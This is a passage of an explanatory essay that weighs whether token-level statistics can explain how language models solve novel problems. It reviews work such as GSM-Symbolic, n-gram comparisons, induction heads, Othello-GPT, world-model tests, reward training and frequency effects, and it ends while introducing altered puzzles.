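# Whether token-level statistical regularities can account for language model performance on novel problems

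## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about how the models arrive at correct solutions. Some hold that a language model relates things only through statistics of the words and symbols it receives. They see evidence of this limitation when accuracy falls after someone adds irrelevant information to a problem or restates it in abstract terms, even though the underlying problem has not changed. The dispute matters most for problems that are new to the model, because it cannot have copied the answers.

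### How a language model produces an answer

Software splits text into *tokens* before a language model processes it. A token can be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

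The simplest program of this kind, an *n-gram model*, counts word sequences. To estimate how probable "left" is after "how many are", it divides the number of times "how many are left" occurs in a corpus (a large collection of text) by the number of times "how many are" occurs. If the preceding words never occur in the corpus, a plain count gives no estimate.

Today's models are transformers, a type of neural network, and don't store such counts. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In *pre-training*, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The developer sets the goal of predicting the next token, but nobody specifies how the network should do it, and the dispute is about what the network ends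 up doing.

Two later additions change what there is to explain. The first is the *chain of thought*, the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once chose a sugar cube, while one that first wrote out candidates, including a pencil and a candle, settled on a coffee bean. Each written step goes back into the model as input, so a long solution can consist of familiar small steps even if the whole is unfamiliar.

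The other addition is reward training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A *reasoning model* is one that its developer has trained, largely in this way, to write long chains of thought. During reward training, the weights change according to whether an answer was correct rather than whether a person once wrote those words. This weakens the model's dependence on the statistics of human text but does not eliminate it. The model can also pick up bad habits from the rewarded problems, such as using every number in a question in the calculation.

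### "Only form" and what follows from it

The best-known statement of the claim is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about the social risks of ever larger models. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". It calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", where *stochastic* means governed by chance. Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew (2021) that the computer reproduces patterns and readers supply the meaning.

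Bender's argument goes back to a 2020 paper she wrote with Alexander Koller. In the definitions she repeats in her lecture slides (Bender 2024), form is marks on a page, bytes or movements of the speech organs, and meaning is a relation between such forms and something outside language. She argues that training text contains only form, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning. Bender and colleagues also argued that, although models of the time did well on tests of language understanding, researchers could show that no understanding was involved by removing accidental cues from the test questions. Most later experiments on mathematical problems similarly alter a question without changing what matters for solving it, then check whether the model still succeeds.

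The phrase "only statistics of tokens" can mean two things. The first is that a text model receives only tokens, which is true by construction, so no experiment could refute it. The second, substantive claim is that *token-level regularities* (patterns tied to particular tokens, such as which words, numbers or phrases tend to occur together) explain models' answers.

The trivial claim does not imply the substantive one, because limiting a program's input does not limit what the program does with it. A pocket calculator receives only key presses, yet its answer to 4,817 × 366 does not depend on how often anyone has pressed those keys. Experiments or an examination of a language model's internals could help show whether it relies more on calculation or on finding similar problems in its training text.

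The argument about form and meaning does not close this gap either. In an arithmetic word problem, most of the relations that determine the answer are in the text. A program could handle "three times as many" correctly without any link to real bread. Some outside knowledge does matter, such as knowing that a slightly burnt roll is still a roll, and how much of it a model can learn from text is an open question. So Bender may be right about meaning even if the model solves the problems by handling these relations correctly, and no accuracy score could prove her wrong.

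The word "statistical" is also ambiguous. In a broad sense, every trained network is statistical because training fits its weights to data, and this includes a network that has learned to add exactly. If the claim is meant in that sense, it rules nothing out. It becomes substantive and testable only if the statistics are tied to particular tokens, so that replacing those tokens while keeping the problem the same should change the model's chance of success.

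### Three readings and four degrees of novelty

Suppose a model correctly answers a new word problem. On the *surface reading*, token-level regularities explain the answer. Phrases like "how many are left" usually go with subtraction, the numbers are of a typical size, and the continuation that fits these cues happens to be correct. On the *learned-procedure reading*, the model applies a method it learned in training, which carries over to new wording but only for familiar kinds of problem. On the *abstract-computation reading*, the model represents the problem's structure (which quantities there are, and which depends on which) separately from its wording, and can combine methods in new ways.

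Each of these readings applies to a particular model on a particular kind of problem. A model could add numbers by a general procedure and still rely on cue words to choose which operation to use. A small model from 2023 may well work differently from a frontier model from 2026.

A *novel problem* is one that is absent from the training data. *Contamination*, the presence of test problems or their answers in that data, can make a problem look novel when it is not, and it is hard to rule out when developers gather text from across the internet. Novelty also comes in four degrees:

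1. New numbers: the wording and the steps stay the same, and only the values differ.
2. New wording: other words, symbols or notation carry the same structure. (New names are a very mild case.)
3. New structure: no training problem calls for the same combination of steps.
4. No known solution: nobody has solved the problem yet.

Success at one degree is weak evidence of success at the next, but much of the literature tests only the first two degrees and draws conclusions about all four.

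### One problem in four versions

Here is a problem of the kind that schoolbooks contain:

> Maria bakes 12 rolls on Monday and three times as many on Tuesday. She sells 20 of them. How many rolls are left?

The answer is 12 + 36 − 20 = 28. Now change it in four ways, one at a time.

- **New names.** Kofi bakes 12 buns on Monday and three times as many on Tuesday, and sells 20. The answer is still 28.
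- **New numbers.** Maria bakes 17 rolls on Monday and four times as many on Tuesday, and sells 29. The steps are the same and the answer is 17 + 68 − 29 = 56.
- **An added irrelevant clause.** The original gets one more sentence: "Five of Tuesday's rolls came out a little darker than the others." The answer is still 28. The tempting mistake is to subtract the five and answer 23.
- **Variables.** Maria bakes *n* rolls on Monday and *k* times as many on Tuesday, and sells *s*. The answer is *n* + *kn* − *s*, which gives 28 again for the original values.

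The versions with new names or numbers are *template variants*, which fill in the same outline differently. The sentence about dark rolls is a *distractor*, information that should not change the answer. More specifically, it is a *NoOp clause*, a distractor that sounds relevant, usually contains a number, and requires no operation. The version with variables is an *abstracted problem*, a term that also covers versions with invented words or unfamiliar symbols.

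| Version | Surface reading | Learned-procedure reading | Abstract-computation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Accuracy shifts with how common the names and objects are in such problems | No change | No change |
| New numbers | Accuracy falls, most of all for unusual numbers | The steps stay right; slips increase only where the arithmetic is harder | The steps stay right; slips increase only where the arithmetic is harder |
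| Added irrelevant clause | Accuracy falls, because the stray number enters the calculation | Accuracy falls if training problems rarely contained idle numbers, and otherwise holds | Accuracy holds, unless the clause is ambiguous |
| Variables | Accuracy falls sharply, because the usual number cues are missing | Accuracy holds for familiar algebra and falls for unfamiliar notation | Accuracy holds for both, apart from the effort of decoding the notation |

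Where the readings predict the same result matters more than where they differ. With new names or new numbers, the learned-procedure and abstract-computation readings both predict a steady score, so a steady score counts against the surface reading but cannot distinguish the other two. With the added clause, a model that has learned "use every number" as part of its method will fail just as a model that follows surface cues does, so a lower score is not special evidence for the surface reading. In the variables version, how the predictions divide depends on how familiar the notation is. None of the four versions contains a new structure, which is needed to distinguish a learned procedure from something more general.

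Steady accuracy across all four versions, with names and numbers that are rare in such problems, would count against the surface reading. Correct answers to problems with a new structure would be stronger evidence still, because training offered no ready link from cue to operation for them. Two different results would count against the learned-procedure reading. A large fall in accuracy when only a name changes would suggest that the model has no portable method, while repeated success with new combinations of steps would suggest that it has more than a stock of familiar ones. Repeated failure on a structure that the model handles well when it is worded differently would count against the abstract-computation reading.

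A defender of the surface reading can explain any success by supposing that the training text contained something similar, and a defender of abstract computation can dismiss any failure as a slip. Neither reply is worth much without an independent check, such as searching the training data or repeating the test. When a model scores lower on a changed version of a problem, part of the drop may be due to contamination that inflated the original score. The drop shows a lack of reasoning only if people who can solve the original don't stumble in the same way on the changed version.

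### What the Apple researchers hypothesised

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment at Apple on 25 models, using altered versions of a popular set of school maths problems. Changing the names in a problem lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers, and adding an irrelevant "NoOp" clause lowered it much more than either. They hypothesised that current models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

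Mirzadeh and colleagues say that models do more than memorise words, and can search for and match more abstract reasoning steps. Writers who cite their paper for the view that models relate things only through token statistics therefore overstate its claim. Matching abstract steps is close to the learned-procedure reading. But they lean towards the surface reading when they cite work on "token bias", where changing a single input token changes the output. They contrast only formal reasoning and pattern-matching, and a learned method that works on familiar problems fits neither very well.

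Their tests also fall short of their definition of logical reasoning, which requires an agent to use logical steps towards a *novel* goal so that merely imitating steps seen before does not count. The test problems are only mildly novel, with different numbers, extra clauses or an irrelevant remark about fruit. Although failure on such problems is informative, success would not have shown reasoning by this definition.

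### How the Safety Report describes the dispute

A group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research for governments. Its account has changed between editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that experts often disagree on whether a system has a given skill. It added that the models' architecture limits compositional reasoning (the chaining of steps) in principle, but that the practical relevance of these limits is unclear. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came closer to the surface reading, noting that some research suggests the systems' reasoning struggles with novel scenarios and relies too much on superficial similarities.

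Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the dispute most openly in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a short update from October 2025. They describe a debate over whether recent gains reflect genuine reasoning or "sophisticated pattern-matching", and explain in a footnote that by "reasoning" they mean only observable behaviour. To support the pattern-matching side, they write that reasoning models' performance can drop by as much as 65% when testers rephrase benchmark questions, citing *GSM-Symbolic*.

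Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple report the 65% fall for an added clause, not for rephrasing, and in Phi-3-mini, a small *open-weight model* (one whose parameters anyone can download) that is not a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1-preview, which is a reasoning model, also declined significantly, but by less. The mistake matters because a 65% fall from rephrasing alone would be strong evidence for the surface reading, since rephrasing changes neither the content nor the steps. The same fall after adding a clause with an irrelevant number would also be expected under the learned-procedure reading.

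Some second-hand accounts attribute the rephrasing sentence to the 2026 edition, but the section on current capabilities there is worded differently. Bengio and colleagues write that accuracy on maths problems can decrease significantly when the problem description includes irrelevant information. They cite the same Apple paper, correctly this time, give no percentage, and treat the effect as a matter of reliability. The evidence still comes from 2024 models. The section also lists tasks that most experts agree the systems cannot do, including maths and science problems that require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning. That judgement, published in February 2026, puts the limit at problems with new structure, a much higher limit than the names, numbers and stray clauses that most of the argument has been about.

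## Could statistics over tokens solve a problem never seen before?

An n-gram model contains nothing except counts, so it is the surface reading in its purest form. Write *c* for the last *n* − 1 tokens and *w* for a candidate next token. The model's estimate of the probability of *w* is

> P(*w* | *c*) = (number of times *w* follows *c* in the corpus) ÷ (number of times *c* occurs in the corpus)

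Most long contexts never occur in any corpus, so the formula has nothing to count. A vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens gives 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token contexts. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built what they call the largest n-gram model ever from 5 trillion tokens of text. That corpus can contain at most 5 × 10¹² ten-token contexts, or one in 2 × 10³⁷ of the possible ones. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰ are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰ were sensible, there would be 10²⁰ sensible contexts, twenty million times more than the corpus can hold.

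A single school problem can have more versions than a training corpus can hold. If the problem about Maria's rolls can use any of a thousand names, a thousand objects and three numbers between 1 and 100, it has 10¹² versions. At about 30 tokens each, they would fill the 5-trillion-token corpus six times over.

When a context doesn't appear in the corpus, the usual remedy is *backoff*, which drops the earliest token and looks again until the remaining words do appear. On a word problem, this discards the information needed for the answer. If the problem ends with "How many rolls are left? The answer is", the longest stretch found in the corpus may well be those last few words, without the 12, the "three times" and the 20 that came earlier. The model then makes the same prediction whether Maria baked 12 rolls or 17. It can only produce the number that most often follows the phrase, so except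 by luck it fails on even the mildest form of novelty, a change of numbers.

Counting does much better on ordinary prose than this suggests. Older n-gram models usually stopped at sequences of five tokens. Liu and colleagues removed that limit. Their "∞-gram" model uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Because a table of all those counts would be impossibly large, they sorted every position in the corpus by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side, so a program can count them in milliseconds. For their main test they used 360 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. They scored a prediction as correct if the counts gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The ∞-gram was correct on 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for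 a five-token model. Where the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, it was correct on more than 75%. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

Much of everyday text can be predicted from existing text. But average predictability over all tokens is a poor guide to problem solving, because most of the tokens in a solution are filler and one wrong number makes the solution wrong.

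Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared a transformer's predictions with those of rules based on token counts. He trained a small transformer (160 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and built 378 distinct rules that use up to the last seven tokens. For each of those tokens, a rule either keeps it, ignores it, or lets any token take its place. For every token of 100 unseen stories, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 78% of the time, or 79% with another measure of closeness. For Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

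These numbers are easy to overinterpret because Nguyen chose the best of hundreds of rules separately for each token, after seeing what the transformer had predicted. A single fixed rule, backoff over seven tokens, matched the transformer's prediction only 56.7% of the time. He calls his result a description and not an explanation, since the method does not predict which rule will fit, and choosing the right rule for each context may be most of what the transformer does. He also writes that the best models of the time clearly go well beyond n-gram rules.

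Transformers are also not naturally suited to counting. Earlier work proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers learn n-gram models with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities less well than methods that simply count.

### Copying a pattern that no corpus contains

Part of the difference comes from *attention heads*, which n-gram tables lack. An attention head lets the computation at one token draw on information from earlier tokens, and training shapes which tokens it draws on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers can continue a pattern. Suppose a prompt contains the invented words "zorvex plimmed", each treated as one token for simplicity, and "zorvex" appears again some lines later.

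1. At "plimmed", the first head stores a record that the preceding token was "zorvex".
2. When "zorvex" comes up again, the second head, called the *induction head*, searches the earlier positions for one whose record matches it.
3. The match is "plimmed", and the head copies that token forward.
4. The copy raises the probability that "plimmed" comes next.

"Zorvex plimmed" never appears in the training data, yet the pair of heads completes it. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the rule "A was followed by B, so after A expect B" works whatever A and B are, so it is not a stored table. Nor is it a token-level regularity, since it isn't tied to particular tokens. Extending the surface reading to cover patterns within the prompt would make it include a small procedure with variables, which it was supposed to exclude. However, an induction head on its own can only repeat, so it cannot subtract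 20 from 48.

It is less clear how much of what models learn from their prompts depends on this mechanism. Olsson and colleagues suggested that most of it might, based on causal evidence for small models and mainly correlational evidence for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial token sequences that switched off all the induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), however, attributes learning from examples mainly to different heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate.

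Researchers have also found heads similar to induction heads that work on something more abstract than tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified heads that copy whole words along with their meaning. When they switched off the ordinary token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages instead of repeating them verbatim. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced three stages in Llama3-70B, an open-weight model. Early heads turn tokens into variables based on how the tokens relate to each other (in "dog, cup, dog", the first and third are the same variable). Middle heads continue the pattern of variables, and late heads look up the token that belongs to the predicted variable. A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language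 models?* (2026), reports that heads of the first type also form in transformers trained from scratch on such a task. These rules are simple, and finding them is far from finding the circuits for word problems.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a general reason to doubt that text alone can take a learner much further. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen any of the things the messages are about, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

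The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can notice that "coconut" occurs in the same contexts as "mango", and reply with the kind of compliment B used to send after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus fails here, because the task requires mapping words to real things as well as reasoning.

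The story supports two conclusions. The first is that the octopus has not learned meaning, which no test of problem solving can settle. The second is a prediction about its behaviour on novel problems. People keep having new things to communicate, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply, and it would eventually fail to give a suitable reply to a new message. This prediction assumes that a learner with only text can use nothing except remembered replies and similarity of wording.

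A second thought experiment challenges the assumption more strongly. A model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program outputs, and must then say what a new program does. Bender and Koller think this is patently unfair, which is their point. They concede, though, that real code includes unit tests, short checks that state an input and the expected output, and that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. That seems a large concession, because much of the written record has the same form as a unit test, such as exercises with worked answers, recipes with results, and questions with replies. Whether a network needs special equipment to learn from this is a question for experiment. Bender and Koller did put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got a useless reply, but one model's failure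 doesn't establish the limits of prediction in general.

The main reply to the octopus argument is that good prediction can require a model of whatever produced the text. For example, the total at the foot of an invoice depends on the lines above it and is seldom the same twice, so past frequencies help very little in predicting it. A network that adds up the lines will make fewer errors than one that memorises old invoices, and training favours whatever reduces errors. This example shows only that adding would reduce errors, not that training will produce a network that adds.

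### A network that tracks a board it has never seen

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested the reply on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's own colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so whether a square is playable depends on the current colour of discs that may have flipped several times.

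Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares from a vocabulary of 60 tokens. The training data did not include the rules, the existence of a board, or the fact that C4 lies next to B4. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To exclude memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%.

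The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a fact from a network's internal activity, to identify the state of a square (black, white or empty). The best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The network's activity therefore contained information about the board, but this didn't show that the network used it. To test that, the researchers altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the computation continue. The predicted moves changed towards those that would be legal on the altered board. The list of moves in the input had stayed the same, so statistics over that list cannot explain the change.

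The first probes were fairly complex, so they may have been computing part of the board state themselves rather than reading it from the network. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler linear representation of the board. A linear probe works well when it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the perspective of the player to move, rather than as black or white. A probe could still score well just by recording who had played where, without tracking flips. To test for this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses as its baseline a board on which no disc ever flips. The linear probe reached 0.99 accuracy and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network's internal activity does reflect the flips.

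This result clearly refutes the idea that training on sequences of tokens can produce only statistics of those tokens. But Othello is a very favourable case, because it has a few exact rules and the network was trained on millions of random games in which every move was legal.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can predict the next token very accurately and still get the underlying system wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered the rules of a system with a finite number of states if and only if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every valid sequence. A program can almost always choose a valid next token without tracking the system's state at all. In a variant of Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, until the board is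 full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used Manhattan taxi rides, converted into sequences of turns such as "north" and "east". A transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time for start-destination pairs absent from its training data. Judging by legal-move tests and probes, it also seemed to have learned the street map. The researchers then applied a stricter test, which checked whether the model allowed exactly the same continuations after two different routes to the same junction, with the same destination ahead. It scored 0.10 out of 1. A model trained on random wanderings scored 0.50, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its routes, the map included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't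 exist.

Because of its bad map, the shortest-route model handled detours poorly. The researchers simulated detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The model trained on random wanderings did far better. In Othello, likewise, a network trained on random games passed the strict tests and one trained on championship games failed them, although existing tests had made the two look similar. Varied training data seem to matter a great deal here, since a model trained on them is penalized for shortcuts that work only on typical cases.

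Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on the same-state test. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

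In a second paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they recovered were nonsense, and each of the five samples of solar systems produced a different one. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

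When researchers trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves alike, even on tasks where the differences between those positions mattered. This is consistent with the earlier probe results, because a network can contain a good representation of the board and still not rely on it when it learns something new.

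*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) responds to the planetary result by tracing the failure to particular features of the set-up, and reports that three added assumptions repair it. One is spatial smoothness, roughly that neighbouring positions should have similar representations. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which ones were neighbours. The length of context also affected which physical model the network learned. If this is right, the nonsense laws came from the set-up and not from next-token prediction itself. However, the people who found the repair already knew Newton's laws.

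None of this supports the n-gram account. The Manhattan data has 4,580 junctions, which make about 21 million pairs of start and destination, and the shortest-route model was trained on 2.9 million routes. It found routes between new pairs by some method other than looking them up. It had apparently learned a patchwork of methods that worked close to the training data and failed when something forced it off course. This is closer to the learned-procedure reading than to either of the others.

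### Does reward training change the premise?

All the networks trained for these experiments learned by predicting the next token. Bender and Koller's argument has the same scope, since they define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings and explicitly exempt systems whose training data contain more than form. Reward training adds such information. For code, checking an answer can mean running it, which provides the information about what programs do that was missing from the Java thought experiment. Running code doesn't connect words to physical things such as coconuts or bears, so the argument about everyday meaning is largely unaffected. But reasoning models no longer learn *only* from the statistics of text.

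Reward training matters less to this question if it only makes a model use more reliably what it had already learned from text. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is largely what happens. They compared models before and after reward training by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the untrained *base models* overtook them with many. The base models could already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models used, and training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, could add new patterns of reasoning.

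An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Reward training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ is about 99% for each), while the trained model solves only the first.

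If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, 256 random guesses will include it about 23% of the time, so a high pass@k means little unless someone also checks the working. I give more weight to a second weakness of the measure. In long solutions, it is hard to distinguish gaining a new ability from becoming more reliable. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a hundred-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so for practical purposes it cannot solve the problem, even though it can do every step. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds more than once in three attempts.

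Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and think better ones could do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim for curriculum training, which controls the order in which a model meets its training problems. The dispute is unresolved, and results on problems with no published answer are more direct evidence than pass@k.

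The dispute over whether reward training adds abilities makes little difference to the surface reading. If it does add them, part of what reasoning models can do did not come from the statistics of human text. If it only brings out existing abilities, next-token prediction had already produced a network that could sometimes solve these problems, and a defender of the surface reading still has to show that the wording of the training text explains those successes.

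## Does accuracy depend on how common the wording was in the training text?

If token-level regularities explain a model's answers, the model should do better on problems whose words and numbers were common in its training text than on equally hard problems whose words and numbers were rare. When a developer has published the training text, researchers can test this by counting how often the words and numbers appear in it. For commercial models, they have to estimate these frequencies.

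### Multiplying by 24 and by 23

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did the counting for GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is a public collection of 800 gigabytes. They counted how often each number occurs there, then gave the model a few worked examples and asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over multiplications by 1 to 50. Their measure of the effect of frequency was the *performance gap*:

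> Δ = accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least common 10%

With two worked examples, the model got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between common and "rare" numbers was 78 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23. Where the model got 88% right, the gap between common and rare numbers was 17 points. The first number in each problem was below 100, and even the rare ones appeared in the training text millions of times.

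A reliable multiplication routine would work equally well for 23 and 24, so GPT-J evidently didn't have one. It is less certain whether frequency caused the errors. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say other factors may be involved. For example, round numbers such as 10 and 20 are probably common in text, and they are also easy to multiply by.

The accuracy gap between common and rarer numbers disappeared on one of their eleven tasks, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Going from two worked examples to eight raised the model's accuracy from 77% to 99.6% and cut the gap from 39 points to zero. Any gap has to disappear as accuracy approaches 100%, but the result still shows that this model could apply a simple rule to rarer numbers as reliably as to common ones. Razeghi and colleagues add that they may have counted the wrong statistic for this task.

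### A common cipher and a rare one

Language models are trained to predict the next word, a process called *autoregression*. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training would make accuracy depend on how probable the task, the correct output and the input are, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, which they chose because they expected the models to make mistakes on them.

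McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Decoding moves each letter back by the same number. A shift of 13 turns "Well" into "Jryy", and a shift of 12 turns it into "Iqxx". The steps are the same, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. They encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" both ways. GPT-4 decoded the shift-13 version perfectly, but for the shift-12 version it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

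The two shifts aren't quite equally hard. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result, so a model that goes in the wrong direction still decodes the common cipher correctly. Changing only the hidden message avoids this problem. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sequences of words and 13% when they were improbable ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't. The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the output did.

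The same group tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative pattern.

### How a working method can still depend on frequency

These results show that probability influences accuracy, but they also include many correct answers that the probability of the output cannot explain. Nobody would guess an improbable string of words, so GPT-4 must have used the actual order of the words when it reversed such strings correctly 53% of the time. Even its failed cipher answer preserves some of the message, since it has the right number of words and the first four have the right lengths.

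A model can combine a working method with expectations about what usually comes next. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to count letters. It was right when the answer was 30 but also answered 30 when the answer was 29, a number that is much rarer in text. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 is ten times as common as 29, and that the model's working favours 29 by five to one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, multiplies the two:

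> odds of 29 against 30 = (5 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 2

The model answers 30, which is wrong. If its working favoured 29 by a thousand to one, the odds would be 100 to 1 for 29, and it would answer correctly. The expectation is the same in both cases, but it determines the answer only when the working is unreliable. This would explain why the effect of frequency disappeared when GPT-J mastered decades and years. It would also make an unreliable method hard to distinguish from a habit of choosing common answers by accuracy alone.

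On the learned-procedure reading, a model should learn a method better if its training text contains many examples of it. The fact that models decode a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 therefore fits that reading as well as the surface reading. Their lower accuracy on improbable messages is better evidence for a token-level influence, because the method stays the same and only the words change.

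The same caution applies to tests of *token bias*, which the Apple researchers cited in support of their view. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested models on syllogisms (arguments from two premises to a conclusion) and the conjunction fallacy (the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone). For example, a person cannot be more likely to be a librarian who plays chess than to be a librarian. According to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), Jiang's team made changes to well-known problems such as changing names, mentioning celebrities and replacing words like "all" with synonyms. For each change, the null hypothesis (the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject) was that the model reasons genuinely.

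Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' success on classic problems depends largely on superficial patterns. But their design equates genuine reasoning with being completely unaffected by wording, so a model fails the test if changing a name reliably affects its performance. Failing does not show that the model has no method, because a model that combined a fairly good method with learned associations with wording would also fail.

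### Famous puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

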